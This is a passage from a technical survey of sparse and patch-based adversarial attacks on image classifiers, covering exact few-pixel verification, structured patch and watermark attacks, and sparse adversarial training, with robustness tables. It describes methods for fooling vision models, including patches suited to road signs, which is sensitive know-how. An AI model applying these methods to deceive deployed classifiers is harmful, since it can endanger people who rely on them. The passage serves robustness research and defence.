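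### Exact verification of a few pixels

A verifier can instead analyse an existing network directly and either prove that an image is safe or produce an adversarial example. If it finishes, the bounds are equal. Finishing is difficult because there are so many pixel sets to check. An MNIST image has about $1.6\times10^{10}$ sets of four pixels, $2.4\times10^{12}$ sets of five and $3.2\times10^{14}$ sets of six.

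Calzone, a verifier by Shapira and co-authors, checks larger blocks of pixels instead of checking these sets one by one. If a network's prediction holds while 40 pixels vary freely, it also holds when any five of them change. Calzone therefore only needs to check a covering design, which is a collection of blocks such that every set of $k$ pixels lies inside at least one block. With seven pixels and a budget of two, seven blocks of three pixels are enough. Each block covers three pairs, and the blocks can be chosen so that no two share a pair, so they cover all 21 pairs.

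Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, describe how Calzone proceeds:

1. Sample 400 blocks of each size up to 99 pixels, and use the results to choose the block sizes with the lowest predicted total time.
2. For each block in the covering, let all its pixels take any value and run a fast verifier that replaces the network's non-linear parts with linear bounds.
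3. If the fast verifier proves the block safe, discard it. If not, cover the block with smaller blocks and try those.
4. When a block has shrunk to $k$ pixels and the fast verifier still fails, solve the problem exactly with mixed-integer programming, which is slow but returns either a proof or an adversarial example.

The fast verifier never passes an unsafe block, but it can fail to verify a safe block because its bounds are loose. Calzone often exceeded a five-hour limit at five pixels, largely because its coverings had 8.4 times as many blocks as the best known theoretical minimum for blocks of equal size.

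The 2024 paper presents CoVerD, which allows blocks of different sizes. It can therefore start from small geometric coverings that exist only for certain image sizes and cut them down to fit the image being verified. At five pixels, its coverings have 15% fewer blocks than the theoretical minimum for blocks of equal size. On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at four pixels and 5.1 times as fast at five, and it verified some images at six pixels within 42 minutes.

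Both verifiers let every pixel in a block change at once, although the attacker may change only $k$ of them. Suppose a linear bound puts the margin at 1.2, and the five pixels of a block can lower it by up to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If all five may change, the bound falls to −0.3 and proves nothing. If only two may change, the bound falls by at most 0.5 + 0.4 and stays positive at 0.3. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) compute tighter bounds of this kind in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*.

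They also prove that the bounds cover the smallest convex set containing all l0 perturbations of an image, which is the box of valid images intersected with a stretched l1 ball. The stretching is needed because a pixel at 0.2 can rise by 0.8 but fall by only 0.2. A linear function has the same minimum over this set as over the l0 perturbations, so using the convex set does not loosen the bound. With this bound, the strongest verifier ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest cases.

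*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) changes how the verifier splits the problem. Earlier verifiers need one block to contain all the changed pixels, whereas FocusBranch can specify some of them and leave the rest open. With a budget of five, for example, it can check whether the prediction holds when pixel 3 and any four others change. If it proves this, it has covered every set of five pixels that contains pixel 3. If it fails, it specifies a second pixel and tries again, using mixed-integer programming only when it has specified all five.

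At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, taking an average of 75 and 151 seconds, respectively. The strongest earlier verifier reached 42.5% and 61.4%. These percentages measure how often the verifier finished verifying a case, not robust accuracy. The tests covered 13 classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but used only ten CIFAR-10 images.

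A budget of five or six pixels on such classifiers is far below the 20 pixels used on large CIFAR-10 models and the 200 used on ImageNet-100, so exact verification can't yet check any of the Sparse-AutoAttack results above. On a small network at five pixels, it could still test the attacks by showing which of the images that survive Sparse-AutoAttack are safe, and for how many the ensemble missed an adversarial example.

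## Patches, rows and other structured sparse perturbations

A sticker on a road sign covers one connected region, so the attacker can change every pixel under it but cannot scatter changes across the image. Zhong and Liu measure such attacks by the number of pixel groups changed rather than the number of single pixels, and extend both Sparse-PGD and Sparse-AutoAttack to attacks limited in this way.

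### Counting groups instead of pixels

A tester first lists the groups $G_1,\dots,G_N$ that an attacker may change, such as every row of the image or every 5 by 5 square. The group l0 norm of a perturbation is the smallest number of groups that together cover all its changed pixels:

$$\Omega_0(\delta)=\min\big\{|J| : \text{every changed pixel lies in some } G_j \text{ with } j\in J\big\}.$$

If each pixel is its own group, $\Omega_0(\delta)$ is the number of perturbed pixels. As with single pixels, the set of perturbations with $\Omega_0(\delta)\le k$ is not convex.

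Counting the changed groups in a perturbation is easy when the groups do not overlap. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* divides the image into separate blocks and counts those that contain a change. Rows can be counted the same way, since each pixel lies in exactly one row. But patches can sit anywhere and overlap, so a pixel near the middle of an image lies in 25 5 by 5 squares. Finding the fewest patches that cover all the changed pixels is a case of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard in general. Repeatedly choosing the square that covers the most remaining pixels can use more squares than necessary.

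Zhong and Liu avoid the problem by counting the groups that the attack has chosen, whether or not a smaller choice would do. Let $v$ be a list of zeros and ones with one entry per group, where every changed pixel must lie in a group with $v_j=1$. Their surrogate $\Omega_0'(\delta,v)$ is the number of chosen groups that contain at least one change. They prove that

$$\Omega_0(\delta)\;\le\;\Omega_0'(\delta,v)\;\le\;\|v\|_0,$$

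so an attack that chooses at most $k$ groups never exceeds the true limit.

The surrogate can overcount when chosen groups overlap. For 3 by 3 patches on CIFAR-10, Zhong and Liu found that the true count was more than 95% of the surrogate at budgets below five patches, and that this share fell as the budget grew. An overlapping choice wastes part of the budget, but the attack can still reach every allowed perturbation by choosing other groups. If $k$ groups can cover a perturbation, then some $v$ with only $k$ ones describes it, so limiting $v$ to $k$ ones permits exactly the same perturbations as limiting the group l0 norm to $k$.

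### From patch positions to pixels

The structured version of Sparse-PGD keeps one continuous score for each group position instead of one for each pixel. It selects the $k$ highest scores to form $v$, then finds the pixels that the selected groups cover. A square patch of side $r$ has $(h-r+1)(w-r+1)$ positions in an $h \times w$ image, because the attack excludes patches that extend past the edge. A 5 by 5 patch has only 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, far fewer than the possible choices of 20 free pixels.

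A single formula turns positions into a pixel mask:

$$m=\min\big(\text{TConv}(v,B),\,1\big).$$

$B$ is the pattern, an array of zeros and ones that is all ones for a square patch. The transposed convolution, TConv, places a copy of the pattern at each chosen position and adds the copies where they overlap. Clipping the sums at 1 then gives the mask.

Take a row of six pixels and a pattern of three neighbouring pixels, which has four possible positions:

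| Chosen positions | After adding the copies | After clipping | Groups chosen | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 |

In the lower row, the surrogate counts three groups, although positions 1 and 3 alone cover the same five pixels.

To update the scores, the attack first estimates how much each pixel would add to the loss, as the unstructured version does. It then sums these estimates over the pixels each position covers, using an ordinary convolution with the same pattern, and multiplies each sum by the slope of the sigmoid. This backward step ignores the clipping, which is not always differentiable.

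Counting shared pixels more than once can steer the attack towards overlapping patches. Suppose six pixels have estimated contributions of 0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0. The convolution gives the four positions of a three-pixel patch totals of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal starting scores and a budget of two patches, the attack picks positions 3 and 4. Their totals sum to 1.3, but the pixels they cover contribute only 0.6 because the convolution counts pixels 4 and 5 twice. Positions 1 and 4 would cover all six pixels and contribute 0.9. Drawing new random scores when the chosen positions stop changing gives the attack another chance to find a better pair.

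Besides squares, Zhong and Liu use patterns shaped like stars and letters. A one-pixel pattern gives the unstructured attack. For rows or columns, the attack copies each entry of $v$ along the whole line.

### Results on patches and rows

The structured ensemble runs the same three attacks as before. Croce and colleagues had already shown that Sparse-RS can place frames around the image border and square patches. Zhong and Liu extend it to other shapes by applying a pattern mask to its patches. They also compare against LOAP, a white-box attack from 2020 that optimises both the location and the contents of a patch.

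The table gives the robust accuracy of ordinary models, models trained against unstructured sparse attacks, and models trained against the patches used in the test. The ImageNet-100 figures come from 500 images.

| Test | Training | No attack | Sparse-RS | LOAP | Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | Ordinary | 93.9% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
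| | Unstructured | 89.8% | 56.4% | 35.0% | 26.7% | 44.3% | 26.7% |
| | Same patches | 89.5% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 56.0% | 73.3% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | Ordinary | 93.9% | 6.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| | Unstructured | 89.8% | 65.5% | 60.0% | 46.9% | 67.5% | 46.7% |
| | Same patches | 87.9% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 72.8% | 81.7% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | Ordinary | 83.0% | 13.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
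| | Unstructured | 86.2% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 10.6% | 33.0% | 10.0% |
| | Same patches | 81.6% | 64.0% | 62.8% | 35.8% | 73.2% | 35.8% |

The sparse-gradient version was the strongest single attack in every row, though it tied with LOAP in one. It was much stronger than the other attacks on the patch-trained models. A developer who tested the ImageNet-100 patch model with only Sparse-RS and LOAP would have reported a robust accuracy above 60%, although the true value is at most 35.8%.

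The ensemble never lowered the best attack's figure by more than 0.6 points, so its other members provide little independent check on the sparse-gradient version. A weakness in that version could go unnoticed.

On the CIFAR-10 model trained against unstructured attacks, Sparse-RS was the stronger attack with 20 free pixels. It left about 62% of the images correctly classified, while the sparse-gradient version left about 85%, a clear case of gradient masking. With one patch, the sparse-gradient version was stronger, leaving 26.7% compared with 56.4% for Sparse-RS. Gradients can evidently help an attack fill a patch even when they mislead it about which scattered pixels to change.

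This success depends on small steps. For structured attacks, Zhong and Liu use a magnitude step of 0.0125 instead of 0.25, so a value needs 80 steps to cross its whole range instead of four. They also cut the mask step to a twentieth and let the chosen positions stay unchanged for 50 iterations instead of three. On the same model with one 5 by 5 patch, restoring any one of these settings to its old value weakened the sparse-gradient version:

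| Setting | Structured value | Unstructured value | Robust accuracy after restoring the unstructured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude step | 0.0125 | 0.25 | 58.1% |
| Mask step on CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 8 | 35.1% |
| Iterations with unchanged positions | 50 | 3 | 36.1% |

With the old magnitude step, the attack was slightly weaker than Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu say that all three settings should be smaller for structured attacks, but in their measurements a larger value worked better for the last one. They attribute the change to a need for more exploitation. This makes sense because the attack has few positions to choose from but must adjust the colours of 25 neighbouring pixels together. Sparse-RS sets every changed value to the limit of its range, which may also be why it does poorly here.

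This sensitivity makes it harder to call the ensemble parameter-free. Zhong and Liu chose the settings on one model and one patch size, so a tester who changes either should try a few step sizes.

### What the patches reveal about unstructured robustness

Training on unstructured examples protected models against patches much less than training on patches did. Zhong and Liu take this as a sign that adversarially trained models do poorly against types of perturbation they were not trained on. But the unstructured ImageNet-100 test also allowed every perturbation in the two-patch test, because two 10 by 10 patches cover at most 200 pixels, which is the unstructured budget.

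The unstructured ensemble left 61.2% of the images correctly classified on the model trained against unstructured attacks, while the two-patch ensemble left 10.0%. Both tests used 500 images and a ResNet-34 that classifies 86.2% of them correctly without an attack, so they almost certainly used the same model and images. If so, the true robust accuracy against attacks that can change any 200 pixels is at most 10.0%, and the unstructured ensemble overestimated it by at least 51 points.

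The same argument applies on CIFAR-10, where two 3 by 3 patches change at most 18 pixels. They left 46.7% of the images correctly classified on a model that appears to be sTRADES, judging by its architecture and its 89.8% accuracy without an attack. With 20 pixels placed anywhere, Sparse-AutoAttack left 61.7% and the longer run of GRS left 55.3%. But on the ordinary models, the unstructured ensemble caused every image to be misclassified, while the patches left a few correct, as expected when the patch attacker has fewer options.

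The patches were also well within the limit these models trained against, which was 1,200 pixels on ImageNet-100 and 120 on CIFAR-10. The short training attack probably rarely produced concentrated, carefully coloured patches, so the models did not learn to resist them.

Testers can address this by adding patch attacks to the unstructured ensemble. A patch attack whose patches cover at most $k$ pixels in total is also valid under a budget of $k$ free pixels, so including it can only tighten the estimate. The unstructured attack might also do better on these models with smaller steps, which Zhong and Liu tested only on an l1-trained model.

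Training against unstructured attacks protected the model far better against rows than against patches. One row of an ImageNet-100 image has 224 pixels, slightly more than the two patches. When the ensemble attacked a single row, the ordinary model classified 5.2% of the images correctly, compared with 65.8% for the model trained against unstructured attacks and 76.6% for a model trained against rows. One likely reason the protection carried over better to rows is that convolutional networks analyse an image in small squares, and a patch can fill such a square completely while a row crosses it as a thin line.

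### Adversarial watermarks

A patch whose colours can take any value is easy to see. Zhong and Liu therefore also cap the change to each value, which makes the pattern look more like a faint watermark. In the algorithm, only the set of allowed magnitudes changes:

$$S_p=\{p : \|p\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_\infty,\; 0\le x+p\le 1\}.$$

The attacks used one circle of 208 pixels or one letter "A" of 1,747 pixels against an ordinary ImageNet-100 model, which classifies 83.0% of the images correctly. The table shows robust accuracy under four caps.

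| Pattern | Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Sparse-RS | 59.0% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 26.4% |
| | Ensemble | 44.2% | 24.0% | 15.6% | 8.8% |
| Letter "A" | Sparse-RS | 14.2% | 12.8% | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| | Ensemble | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The letter covers about 3.5% of the image, and changes of at most 8/255 inside it were enough to fool the model on nearly every image. A cap of 64/255 lets the circle's pixels change by almost the same total amount, but the model still classified more than four times as many images correctly with the circle as with the letter. At least on this model, spreading the change over a larger area worked better than concentrating it.

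Zhong and Liu report watermark results only for the ordinary model. A watermark capped at 8/255 stays within the usual l-infinity budget, so models trained against l-infinity attacks should resist it much better.

### Group-sparse attacks without a fixed budget

Other group-sparse attacks look for a small perturbation without a stated budget. An early example, *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018), adds a penalty to the attack's objective to favour changes confined to a few groups. It minimises the total with ADMM, which splits a hard problem into easier parts and solves them in turn.

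Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use a smooth penalty that works with ordinary gradient descent. Their attack is called ATOS, for Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity. It slides a window across the image and adds up, over all window positions $b$,

$$\sum_b\left(1-\exp\Big(-\frac{\sum_{i\in b}\delta_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\right).$$

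A window adds 0 to the sum if it has no changes and almost 1 if it has even one change much larger than $\sigma$. ATOS starts with a large $\sigma$, for which the penalty is convex, and halves $\sigma$ in stages until the sum approaches a count of the changed windows. At the end it rounds the image to the usual 256 colour levels, which sets the smallest changes to zero. If the model does not predict the attacker's chosen class, ATOS gives the classification loss more weight and starts again.

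The changes cluster because the windows overlap. With 4 by 4 windows that move one pixel at a time, as on CIFAR-10, a single changed pixel falls in 16 windows. Also changing the pixel beside it raises the total to 20, while changing a distant pixel instead raises it to 32.

On a small CIFAR-10 network, ATOS fooled the model on every image with an average of 15 changed pixels. GSE, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, succeeded on 98.6% of the images and changed 29. On an ImageNet ResNet-152, ATOS succeeded on every image and GSE on 98.4%, but ATOS changed more pixels (666 against 558) in fewer windows (998 against 1,392). ATOS changed fewer pixels in only three of the six group-wise tests without a limit on magnitude, although Heshmati and colleagues say it does so in most cases. The window counts for ATOS on an ImageNet transformer equal its pixel counts (860 of each in one test),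 which looks like a copying error.

These window counts are not comparable with Sparse-PGD's budgets, because Heshmati and colleagues count every 8 by 8 window that contains a change, again moving the window one pixel at a time. A single 5 by 5 patch in the middle of an image counts as one group in Sparse-PGD but overlaps 144 of these windows, about as many as ATOS's average of 146 on CIFAR-10.

The 100% success rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because ATOS may change as many pixels as it needs. Heshmati and colleagues report average perturbation sizes on ordinarily trained models and do not compare ATOS with Sparse-PGD or LOAP. For two robust ImageNet models, they show only example images, in which the changes often resemble features of the new class. ATOS may therefore be more useful for showing which regions a model relies on than for measuring robust accuracy at a given budget.

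### Thin strokes, and guarantees against patches

Sparse-RS places one square patch, but an attacker may do better with several thin shapes. In reruns on the same hardware, Gupta and colleagues covered a nominal 2% of each image with about 20 rectangles of 24 by 2 pixels. Within 10,000 queries, they fooled an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 on 98.4% of the images, compared with 92.4% for the patch version of Sparse-RS. The comparison slightly favours the rectangles because the attack stops adding them when the average coverage over a batch of images reaches 2%, so a single image can exceed the limit. Ellipses and circles of similar area also worked well.

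A recent verification method bounds robustness to grouped changes from below. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide the image into non-overlapping blocks and let the attacker change $k$ of them, each by a Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$. Since checking every choice of blocks takes too long, they replace the choice with one convex condition on the changes $\delta_g$ in each block $g$:

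$$\sum_g\|\delta_g\|_2\le k\varepsilon.$$

This relaxation is the group version of replacing the l0 limit with an l1 limit. The relaxed set contains every perturbation in the original set, so a proof for it also covers the original attack. On average, the relaxation raised the attacker's best possible score by only 0.34% and took less than 3% of the time.

On an adversarially trained network, Nakagawa and colleagues verified 91% of the images, against at most 70% for earlier methods. Part of this gain comes from considering a narrower attack, since the earlier methods allow changes across the whole image. The tests used images of digits. The cap on each block excludes the unlimited colour changes that Zhong and Liu allow.

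Because the blocks are fixed, the guarantee also does not cover every patch the size of one block. A patch that straddles a corner where four blocks meet can change all four, so a proof for one changed block does not apply. Covering every position requires a proof for four changed blocks, a much stronger condition that the network may not satisfy.

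## Adversarial training with Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu use Sparse-PGD to both train and test models. Their two training procedures, sAT and sTRADES, use the same attack but different losses.

### Why 20 iterations have to be enough

A tester runs an attack once on each test image, so 10,000 iterations are practical. In training, the attack has to produce a new adversarial example for every image in every epoch (one pass through the training set), because an example made for an earlier version of the model may no longer work. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and Zhong and Liu train for 100 epochs, so they need 5 million examples. With 20 iterations per example, sAT took Zhong and colleagues about five and a quarter hours on one NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada card, according to their later paper on fast training. At the same speed, 10,000 iterations would take more than 100 days.

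The model learns only from the perturbations that the attack finds during training. If the attack misses an adversarial example for an image, the loss on that image stays low and the update does little to remove the weakness. The model can also lower its loss without becoming robust, by developing gradients that mislead the attack.

Random search works poorly in such short runs, although it is the stronger attack on many models after 10,000 queries. With 20 queries, Sparse-RS can test only a random starting set and 19 changes to it, while each Sparse-PGD iteration uses gradients to estimate the effect of every pixel. Zhong and Liu report that training with 20 iterations of Sparse-RS gave trivial robustness, but they don't give figures. Even if each Sparse-PGD iteration counts as three queries, the same computation would allow Sparse-RS only 60 queries, which is still too few.

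Zhong and Liu also report trivial results from training with the other gradient-based sparse attacks, apart from PGD0.

### sAT, the ordinary form

sAT applies the min-max objective directly. For each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, it repeats these steps:

1. Run Sparse-PGD on the current model for up to 20 iterations, untargeted and with the cross-entropy loss.
2. Add the resulting perturbations to the images.
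3. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the altered images with their correct labels.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower this loss.

The unaltered images never enter the loss.

Stopping the attack at the first misclassification matters more in training than in testing. When Zhong and colleagues trained sAT models without the early stop, training diverged with a training budget of 120 pixels. With 40 pixels it finished, but the model suffered catastrophic overfitting, meaning it resisted the training attack but failed against Sparse-AutoAttack. They argue that continuing the attack past the first misclassification can make the parameter gradients too large, and that stopping early avoids this while still producing a perturbation that fools the model.

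sAT remains unstable even with the early stop. Its robust accuracy fluctuated considerably during training, so Zhong and Liu used sTRADES to test their design choices.

### The TRADES loss and sTRADES

sTRADES replaces the loss in step 3 with one that also includes the unaltered image. The loss comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

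$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that it gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to change the answer. The split holds for any set of allowed perturbations, including sparse ones.

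Reducing a classifier's natural error can increase the error an attacker adds, and vice versa. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes whose correct labels alternate. The attacker can move any point by the width of one stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but the attacker can fool it on every point. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the points, but the attacker can't increase its error.

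The TRADES loss has one term for each kind of error. Let $P_r(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to class $r$ on image $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. The loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log P_y(x) \;+\; \mu \sum_{r=1}^{K} P_r(x)\,\log\frac{P_r(x)}{P_r(x+\delta)}.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the perturbation, which is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight $\mu$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much robustness counts relative to accuracy.

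Suppose there are three classes, of which the first is correct. The model's probabilities are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 for the unaltered image and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for the altered one. The first term is $-\log 0.8 \approx 0.22$ and the divergence is about 0.54, so with $\mu = 6$ the loss is about 3.48. sAT would use only $-\log 0.3 \approx 1.20$, which falls to zero only when the model is certain of the correct class on the altered image. The divergence is zero whenever both images get the same probabilities, even if the correct class gets only 0.8. Because the divergence doesn't depend on the label, it would also be zero for a model that gave the same probabilities for every image, and only the first term prevents this.

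Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight $\mu$ on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations. Raising $\mu$ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and then 50.6%. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, fell from 91.3% to 87.0% and then 81.7%.

The original TRADES method also uses the divergence to generate the adversarial examples. Zhong and Liu use the TRADES loss only to update the parameters, and their attack still maximises the cross-entropy. sTRADES therefore takes little more time than sAT, about five and a half hours on CIFAR-10.

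### Three changes to the attack

Zhong and Liu changed Sparse-PGD in three ways for training. They tested each change with sTRADES on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels. The final settings gave 61.7%.

During training, Zhong and Liu randomly pick either the sparse-gradient or the unprojected version of Sparse-PGD's backward function for each batch. Running both in turn, as in testing, would double the attack's running time.

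| Backward function in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse gradient only | 41.5% |
| Unprojected gradient only | 39.4% |
| Switch every five epochs | 51.5% |
| Random choice for each batch | 61.7% |

Mixing the two versions helped much more than choosing the better one. Choosing randomly also beat switching every five epochs by 10 points, although the model sees each version about half the time in both cases. A possible reason is that five epochs are about 1,950 batches, long enough for the model to adapt to one version and lose some of its resistance to the other. Zhong and Liu don't test this explanation.

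Training uses a larger attack budget than testing, so the attack can change more pixels. Of the three ideas, this one, which Zhong and Liu took from l1 training, gave the largest gain.

| Pixels in training | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the test budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Robust accuracy | 34.0% | 39.7% | 54.5% | 61.7% | 60.2% | 55.5% |

A larger training budget partly makes up for the weakness of a short attack. In 20 iterations, Sparse-PGD often misses the most damaging pixels, but it is more likely to include them when it can perturb more pixels. Zhong and colleagues found that a larger training budget increases the overlap between the pixels chosen in training and those that Sparse-AutoAttack later chooses. Some of this increase is due to chance, since a random set of 120 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image contains 2.3 of any given 20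 pixels on average, compared with 0.4 for a random set of 20.

Zhong and Liu don't explain why robust accuracy falls again beyond 120 pixels. Larger budgets do make the training problem harder. In experiments with one-step attacks, Zhong and colleagues found that larger budgets led to unstable training and lower clean accuracy.

Zhong and Liu apparently chose the factor of six on the same test images they used for the final result, since they report 61.7% in both places. This could make the result slightly too good, but it can't explain a gain of almost 28 points.

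A larger attack budget can allow more patches or larger ones. Zhong and Liu trained one model against more 3 by 3 patches than the test allowed, and another against the same number of larger patches. Under an attack with two 3 by 3 patches, the model trained against more patches classified 72.3% of the images correctly, and the one trained against larger patches 67.9%.

In training, Zhong and Liu have the attack draw new random scores less often, after the mask has stayed unchanged for ten iterations instead of three.

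| Unchanged iterations before new scores | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 51.7% | 61.7% | 60.0% |

With a limit of 3, an attack that keeps getting stuck can start over about five times in 20 iterations. Each set of pixels then gets about four iterations, barely enough to colour them fully. With a limit of 10, the attack can start over only once in time to benefit. A limit of 20 effectively switches the rule off, because the attack ends before it can use the new scores. New scores therefore add only 1.7 points in training, the difference between the last two columns, compared with nearly 16 in the long test runs on an l1-trained model.

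Zhong and Liu give one number for each setting and don't report how much it varies between training runs, so small differences such as this one may be due to chance.

### Training and testing on the same weak attack

Zhong and Liu also trained models on PGD0's examples, using the settings from Croce and Hein's original paper, once with ordinary adversarial training and once with TRADES. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels.

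| Attack | PGD0, ordinary loss | PGD0, TRADES loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| PGD0 | 56.0% | 61.1% |
| SAIF | 47.9% | 67.9% |
| Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | 9.9% | 27.3% |
| Sparse-RS | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 2.4% | 4.5% |

When tested with PGD0, these models appear to resist sparse attacks on more than half the images. Almost all of this robustness disappears under Sparse-AutoAttack. The two models did worse than the four trained against l-infinity perturbations, whose training included no sparse examples.

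A random search without gradients revealed the problem by breaking nearly all the images. Running the same attack for longer does not reveal it, since the models resisted even Zhong and Liu's strengthened version of PGD0. Adding a different gradient attack doesn't necessarily help either, since the TRADES model resisted SAIF even better than it resisted PGD0.

The larger training budget of sAT and sTRADES may explain part of their lead over these models. It can't explain all of it, because sTRADES kept 34.0% even when it trained with only 20 pixels.

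The same failure occurred on CIFAR-100. With a budget of 10 pixels, robust accuracy fell from 29.9% under PGD0 to 6.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack for the ordinary loss, and from 46.3% to 10.2% for TRADES.

Models trained with Sparse-PGD can also have gradient masking, as sAT did. But sAT still keeps 36.2% accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack, fifteen times that of the PGD0 model trained with the same loss.

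### Robustness of the trained models

The next table gives each model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack. The l1 rows show the best model among those trained against l-infinity, l2 or l1 perturbations. On both CIFAR sets, that was an l1 model. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Data and test budget | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
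| | l1-APGD | 80.7% | 16.9% |
| | sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| | sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | Ordinary | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| | l1-APGD | 63.2% | 18.5% |
| | sAT | 67.0% | 41.6% |
| | sTRADES | 70.9% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% |
| | sAT | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| | sTRADES | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| GTSRB, 600 pixels | Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| | sAT | 99.8% | 85.4% |

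On CIFAR-10, sTRADES was 44.8 points more accurate under attack than the best l1 model and 9.1 points more accurate on unaltered images. Both use the same small network, so size can't explain the gap. Zhong and Liu suggest that l1 training does better than training with the other two norms partly because l1 attacks tend to be fairly sparse.

Zhong and Liu trained separate CIFAR-10 models for tests with 10, 15 and 20 pixels. sTRADES had robust accuracies of 71.6%, 63.7% and 61.7%, compared with 45.9%, 29.0% and 16.9% for the best l1 model, so its lead grew with the pixel budget. sAT had robust accuracies of 57.4%, 37.6% and 36.2%. Its clean accuracy fell from 86.4% to 80.9% and then rose to 84.5%, an irregular pattern consistent with unstable training.

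Zhong and Liu write that sTRADES beats sAT in both robustness and accuracy. This is true of their CIFAR results, but on ImageNet-100 sTRADES was more robust and slightly less accurate. The ImageNet-100 figures for sTRADES come from the later paper by Zhong and colleagues, who write that they left this run out because of the compute it required, although their results include it.

Other attacks have already lowered some of these figures, to 55.3% for sTRADES on CIFAR-10 with GRS and to 10.0% for sAT on ImageNet-100 with two patches. The patch result matters more in practice, since an attacker would probably find a compact patch easier to apply than scattered pixels.

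The traffic-sign results also depend heavily on the setup. For the results in the table, Zhong and Liu enlarged the signs to 224 by 224 pixels and allowed 600 changed pixels. They appear to have trained with 1,200 pixels, only twice the test budget. Zhong and colleagues later trained a smaller network with 72 pixels and tested it with 12. In that setup, robust accuracy was 43.2% for sAT and 67.4% for sTRADES, with clean accuracy of 98.4% and 97.8%. sAT classified about 96% of the images correctly under either version of Sparse-PGD alone, so its gradients were again misleading.

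### Higher clean accuracy on ImageNet-100

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, as it does on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, however, the sAT model classified 86.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 83.0% for the ordinary model, and Zhong and Liu do not explain why.

The difference may be partly chance, since it amounts to 431 correct answers against 415 on 500 test images. The perturbations may also act as data augmentation, meaning altered copies of training images that help a model generalise. But the PGD0-trained model reached only 76.0%, and models trained against rows or patches reached 80.0% to 81.6%, so training on sparse changes doesn't always have this effect. The ordinary model may also have had a less favourable training schedule. Zhong and Liu describe the schedule only for their adversarially trained models. The result is therefore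 weak evidence that sparse adversarial training improves clean accuracy.

### Softer labels and added noise

Zhong and colleagues later improved both procedures while keeping the 20 iterations. They replaced each label with a running average of the model's earlier predictions, called a soft label because it spreads some probability over other classes. In most runs they also changed random pixels in each training image before the attack, but the improved sAT model for CIFAR-10 uses only the soft labels. The table shows robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

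| Data and test budget | sAT | sAT, improved | sTRADES | sTRADES, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 36.2% (84.5%) | 55.5% (80.4%) | 61.7% (89.8%) | 65.5% (82.2%) |
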